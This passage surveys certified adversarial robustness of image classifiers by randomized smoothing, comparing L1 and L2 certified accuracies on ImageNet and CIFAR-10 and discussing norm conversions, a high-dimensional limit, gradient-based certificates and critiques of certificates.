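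Pretrained denoisers have so far mainly improved L2 certificates. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, so they suit Gaussian smoothing. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) all build on denoisers and certify L2 radii. There does not seem to be comparable work with uniform, Laplace or splitting noise. However, because pixel values are bounded, these L2 certificates also imply L1 certificates, and any image with an L2 radius of 3 has an L1 radius of 9.

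## How certified L1 accuracy compares with Gaussian L2 results

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5 with Gaussian noise. In 2020, Yang and colleagues certified 55% at an L1 radius of 0.5 with uniform noise. Both groups trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, so these are among the easiest L1 and L2 results to compare. The L1 guarantee is weaker, though, because every change with an L1 distance below 0.5 also has an L2 distance below 0.5, and the L2 certificate covers many other changes.

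### Certified accuracy at the same numerical radius

L2 results have improved a good deal since 2019, largely because of pretrained denoisers. In the method Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, a diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy of the input in a single step, and a pretrained classifier labels the result. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the Gaussian certificate applies unchanged.

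The table compares ImageNet results. The L2 rows come from two 2025 papers that build on this method. The denoiser alone has 552 million parameters.

| Distance | Method | Classifier and training | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Uniform noise, 2020 | ResNet-50, noise augmentation | 55% | 49% | 46% | 42% |
| L1 | Uniform noise, 2020 | ResNet-50, stability training | 60% | 55% | 51% | 48% |
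| L2 | Gaussian noise and denoiser, 2022 method rerun in 2025 | BEiT (305 million parameters), no fine-tuning | 64% | 52% | 35% | 24% |
| L2 | The same, with σ chosen for each image, 2025 | BEiT (305 million), fine-tuned | 61% | 48% | 34% | 17% |
| L2 | Gaussian noise and denoiser, 2025 | BEiT-v2 (87 million), fine-tuned on badly denoised images | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The last row is from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Hedayatnia and colleagues observe that the denoiser estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the denoised images differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. During fine-tuning, they therefore adjust each noise draw in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, denoise the image and train on the result. They tested on only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

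The row above it describes a single classifier, whereas all the other rows pick the best σ separately for each radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev use one smoothed network to choose σ for an image and a second one to classify it. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ cannot change and the radius within which the label cannot change at that σ. The method takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better at radii up to 1.5, but certifies nothing at 2.0. The argument does not depend on Gaussian noise, so a designer could also use the method to choose λ for an L1 defence.

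For CIFAR-10, the table shows ordinary accuracy in brackets. Hedayatnia and colleagues took the 2019 figures from the original papers and tested both denoiser methods themselves on 500 images.

| Distance | Method | Classifier and training | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Uniform noise, 2020 method rerun in 2021 | Wide ResNet 40-2, noise augmentation | 70.5% (84.0%) | 58.4% (78.7%) |
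| L1 | DSSN, 2021 | Wide ResNet 40-2, splitting noise | 72.3% (81.5%) | 63.1% (77.9%) |
| L2 | Gaussian noise, 2019 | ResNet-110, noise augmentation | 43.0% (75.0%) | 22.0% (66.0%) |
| L2 | SmoothAdv, 2019 | ResNet-110, attacks on the smoothed classifier during training | 63.4% (80.1%) | 39.6% (62.2%) |
| L2 | Gaussian noise and denoiser, 2022 method rerun in 2025 | ResNet-110, fine-tuned | 57.0% (79.0%) | 42.8% (72.8%) |
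| L2 | Gaussian noise and denoiser, 2025 | ResNet-110, fine-tuned on badly denoised images | 62.8% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) |

At a radius of 1.0, the gap between the best L1 and L2 figures is 16 points. Uniform noise leads Gaussian noise by 36 points when both networks use noise augmentation alone, but by 19 points when the Gaussian network uses SmoothAdv. On ImageNet, the best L2 figures are now higher than those for uniform noise at radii up to 1.5, but the older L1 networks still lead at 2.0 and above. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy is 43% in L1 for uniform noise with stability training and 29% for the best L2 method.

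Neither table includes the results of Lin and colleagues, whose estimates do not describe the network's own votes. Their comparison lists a certified accuracy of 74.0% at an L2 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 for UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise. Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others stretches the certified region, so a single number for the region's size may not be an L2 radius in the usual sense.

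### Converting one radius into the other

Converting an L1 radius into an L2 radius is costly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change to d values satisfies

‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂,

with equality when the attacker changes every value by the same amount. An L1 radius of r therefore guarantees only an L2 radius of r/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and for ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels it is about 388. An L1 radius of 4, which is large by published standards, guarantees an L2 radius of 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet.

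How much this matters depends on the attack.

| Change to the image | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| One colour channel of one pixel from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 values by one level each | 3.9 | 0.12 |
| Every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one level | 12 | 0.22 |
| Every value of an ImageNet picture by one level | 590 | 1.52 |

An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers a change of two levels to every value in the image. The same change has an L1 distance of 24, far beyond any published L1 certificate. The required radii are much closer when a single pixel turns from black to white, which takes an L1 radius of 3 or an L2 radius of 1.73 to cover.

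Some L2 certificates now cover changes as large as those in the early adversarial examples that AlexNet labelled as ostriches, but L1 certificates do not. Those examples were photographs with faint changes spread over the whole image. An average distortion of 0.0065 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 2.5 for a 224 × 224-pixel image, and to an L1 distance in the hundreds if the change is spread fairly evenly.

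L2 certificates can also compete with L1 certificates on accuracy at L1 radii. If altered images must keep their pixel values between 0 and 1, an L2 radius R of at least 1 covers every L1 distance below R². Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 56% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.5, so the same 56% holds at an L1 radius of 2.25. Uniform noise with stability training certifies 48% at the smaller L1 radius of 2.0. At an L1 radius of 4, the L2 certificate gives 40% and uniform noise gives 39%. At 9, the L2 certificate gives 29%, while uniform noise at σ = 3.5 cannot certify anything beyond about 8, even with the same limits on pixel values.

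These conversions compare a large pretrained system with a ResNet-50 from 2020, and the uniform figures would rise slightly if they also used the pixel limit. DSSN does better than uniform noise on ImageNet too. Still, a Gaussian defence with a good denoiser is worth considering for an L1 guarantee on ImageNet today, because it also protects against small changes spread across the whole image.

On CIFAR-10, noise designed for L1 still certifies many more images than Gaussian noise. DSSN certifies 36.5% of images at an L1 radius of 4. A Gaussian certificate for that radius requires an L2 radius of 2, at which the per-image method of Sun, Mao and Vechev certifies 6.7%. Small images seem to tolerate strong noise less well than large ones, perhaps because fewer pixels show each part of the object. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports that at σ = 1, the denoising method without fine-tuning had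 an ordinary accuracy of 56% on ImageNet, despite its 1,000 classes, but only 48% on CIFAR-10.

### A limit on radii in high dimensions

Yang and colleagues proved a limit on how much L1 radii can grow with the number of values in an image, which is 49 times larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. The limit holds for any smoothing method that uses only the labels' probabilities under the noise. The noise may depend on the image in any way, so the limit applies to splitting noise too.

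Their theorem assumes that smoothing is useful in two respects:

- **Robustness:** if a label has a probability of at least 1/2 + s at an image, it keeps at least 1/2 at every image within distance ε.
- **Accuracy:** for any two images at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier gives a label probabilities that differ by at least ℓ between them.

The accuracy condition prevents a trivial solution. With extremely strong noise, all images look alike and every prediction is robust, but the classifier is useless.

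For L1 and L2 distance, the conditions conflict when the certified radius is too large. If s = 0.05, a label with 55% of the vote has a certified radius of ε. Any base classifier's vote can then differ by at most about 11 percentage points between two images within ε of each other. Otherwise, one could construct another classifier whose label falls from 55% to below 50% over the same distance. If ε were larger than 1, the 11-point limit would apply to images exactly 1 apart, and an accuracy condition with ℓ = 0.2 would fail. The radius therefore cannot exceed 1, however many values the image has.

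For a general Lp distance, where p = 1 gives L1 and p = 2 gives L2, the certified radius is at most a constant times

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

For L1 and L2, this limit is a constant. For L∞, where the attacker may change every value by up to the radius, it shrinks as 1/√d. Yang and colleagues derive this by treating smoothing as a map from images to distributions of noisy copies. The map has to keep nearby images close together and distant images apart, and the geometry of the two spaces makes that harder as d grows. For example, d changes of size 1, each to a different value and with a random sign, add up to a change of size 1 in L∞ distance, while independent steps in the space of distributions accumulate to at least about √d.

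Yang and colleagues point out that their L1 radii are of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as the theorem suggests. This is weak support for the theorem, because the strongest uniform noise in their experiments (σ = 3.5) caps the radius at 6.1 for images of any size, so the experiments could not have shown much larger radii on ImageNet. Within that range, ImageNet does better at large radii. At a radius of 4.0, stability training gives 39% certified accuracy on ImageNet and 28% on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

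The accuracy condition is also demanding for L1 distance, because it requires the classifier to distinguish images that differ in a single colour channel of a single pixel, whereas photographs of different objects differ almost everywhere. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.25 per value on average, their L1 distance is 768. For two ImageNet images, it is about 37,600. With uniform noise at λ = 60, the noise distributions around the two CIFAR-10 images would overlap by only about 0.2%, so an ideal classifier that had to distinguish only those two images could do so almost perfectly and still have an L1 radius close to 60.

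Real networks cannot classify images under noise 120 times as wide as the pixel range, so published L1 radii seem to reflect what networks can learn more than the theorem's limit. The limit is a more serious obstacle for L∞ attacks, which may change every pixel value, because the L∞ distance between two images cannot exceed 1.

### More information from the same noisy copies

The limit assumes that the certificate uses nothing but label probabilities. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, also use the gradient of the top label's vote share p, which describes how fast p changes as the input moves in each direction. For Gaussian noise, the gradient is

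∇p(x) = E[ε · f(x + ε)]/σ²,

where f is 1 if the base classifier returns the top label and 0 otherwise. One can therefore estimate it from the noise vectors and the votes, without looking inside the network.

The ordinary certificate must hold for any base classifier with the observed p_A. The new one must hold only for those that also have the observed gradient, so the worst case is less bad. The improvement is largest for images with a low p_A.

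An extreme case shows why this helps more with L1 than with L2. With p_A = 0.9, the worst base classifier for Gaussian noise has a flat boundary at a distance of 1.28σ, and its gradient has the greatest possible length. If the measured gradient has that length, the base classifier must have this boundary, and the gradient gives its direction. Suppose the gradient is spread equally over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who changes one value by t gets only t/55 closer to the boundary, so the L1 radius is about 71σ, while the L2 radius is still 1.28σ. If the whole gradient fell on one value, both radii would stay at 1.28σ.

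Real gradients are shorter and less even, so the actual gain is far smaller. Mohapatra and colleagues report significant improvements in L1 radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and smaller ones in L2. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Higher-Order Certification For Randomized Smoothing* (2020), one reviewer saw a higher L1 radius for Gaussian smoothing but no better L2 radius. The method is appealing because a single Gaussian classifier can give good certificates for several distances at once.

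Gaussian smoothing makes the vote share so smooth that its derivatives of all orders at one image determine it everywhere. In principle, these derivatives could be used to compute exactly where the top label loses its majority, so the limit for label probabilities does not apply to methods that use them. In practice, even the gradient has one component per input value, and estimating it directly takes too many samples. Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this by estimating only a few summary quantities, such as the gradient's length.

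*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives tight upper bounds on how much gradient information can help. According to *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), higher-order information is hard to use. That paper instead proposes sampling votes under a second noise distribution, which also rules out some of the worst-case classifiers. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier method that uses many more statistics of the base classifier is about 100 times slower than ordinary certification.

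The gradient approach does not apply directly to uniform noise, because Mohapatra and colleagues' formulas require a smooth density and the uniform density jumps at its edges.

### What an L1 certificate is worth in practice

Some attacks aim for a small L1 distance. Levine and Feizi cite one example, the elastic-net attack that Chen, Sharma and colleagues published in 2018. It searches for a change δ to the input that produces a wrong label, while penalizing β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², where β weights the L1 term. After each step, it shrinks the change to each input value by a fixed amount and sets the smallest changes to zero, so the attack alters fewer values. An L1 certificate rules out this attack within the certified radius, and is most useful where an attacker or a sensor fault can affect only a few values.

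Protection at large radii greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. The DSSN network that certifies 36.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 4.0 classifies only 55.0% of clean images correctly. Suppose an undefended network classifies 95% of clean images correctly and every attack on it succeeds. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defended network is sure to make fewer mistakes only when attackers alter more than about 52% of the images. For the DSSN network that does best at a radius of 0.5, the threshold is about 16%. Protection at a large L1 radius therefore makes sense when attacks are common or when a successful attack is far more harmful than an ordinary mistake.

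In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of label, but it does not show that the current label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. An attacker with a large enough budget can move an image so far into the region of a wrong label that the wrong label is certified. Users who read "certified" as "safe" may drop other defences.

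The guarantee is stronger than this warning may suggest, though the warning is fair about how people use certificates. If a received image has a certified radius of r, every image within r of it has the same label. Because distance is symmetric, that includes the original if the attacker moved it by less than r, so the attack did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this when the attacker's budget is known, and add that the label may still be wrong. The budget is hard to know, especially in L1, where a faint change to the whole picture exceeds every published radius, and rotating or shifting a photograph can too.

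Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can guide an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, and they want only trusted users to see the certificates. Hiding them may help against outsiders with limited access, but not in the threat model behind the L1 certificates, where the attacker knows the classifier and can compute the certificates independently.

*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on scaling up networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, also argues that randomized smoothing's rate of false certificates, even at 0.1%, is too high for security-critical uses, and that its thousands of runs per image take too much computation. For L1 distance, DSSN eliminates these false certificates and needs fewer runs, but a network with a built-in bound needs only one.
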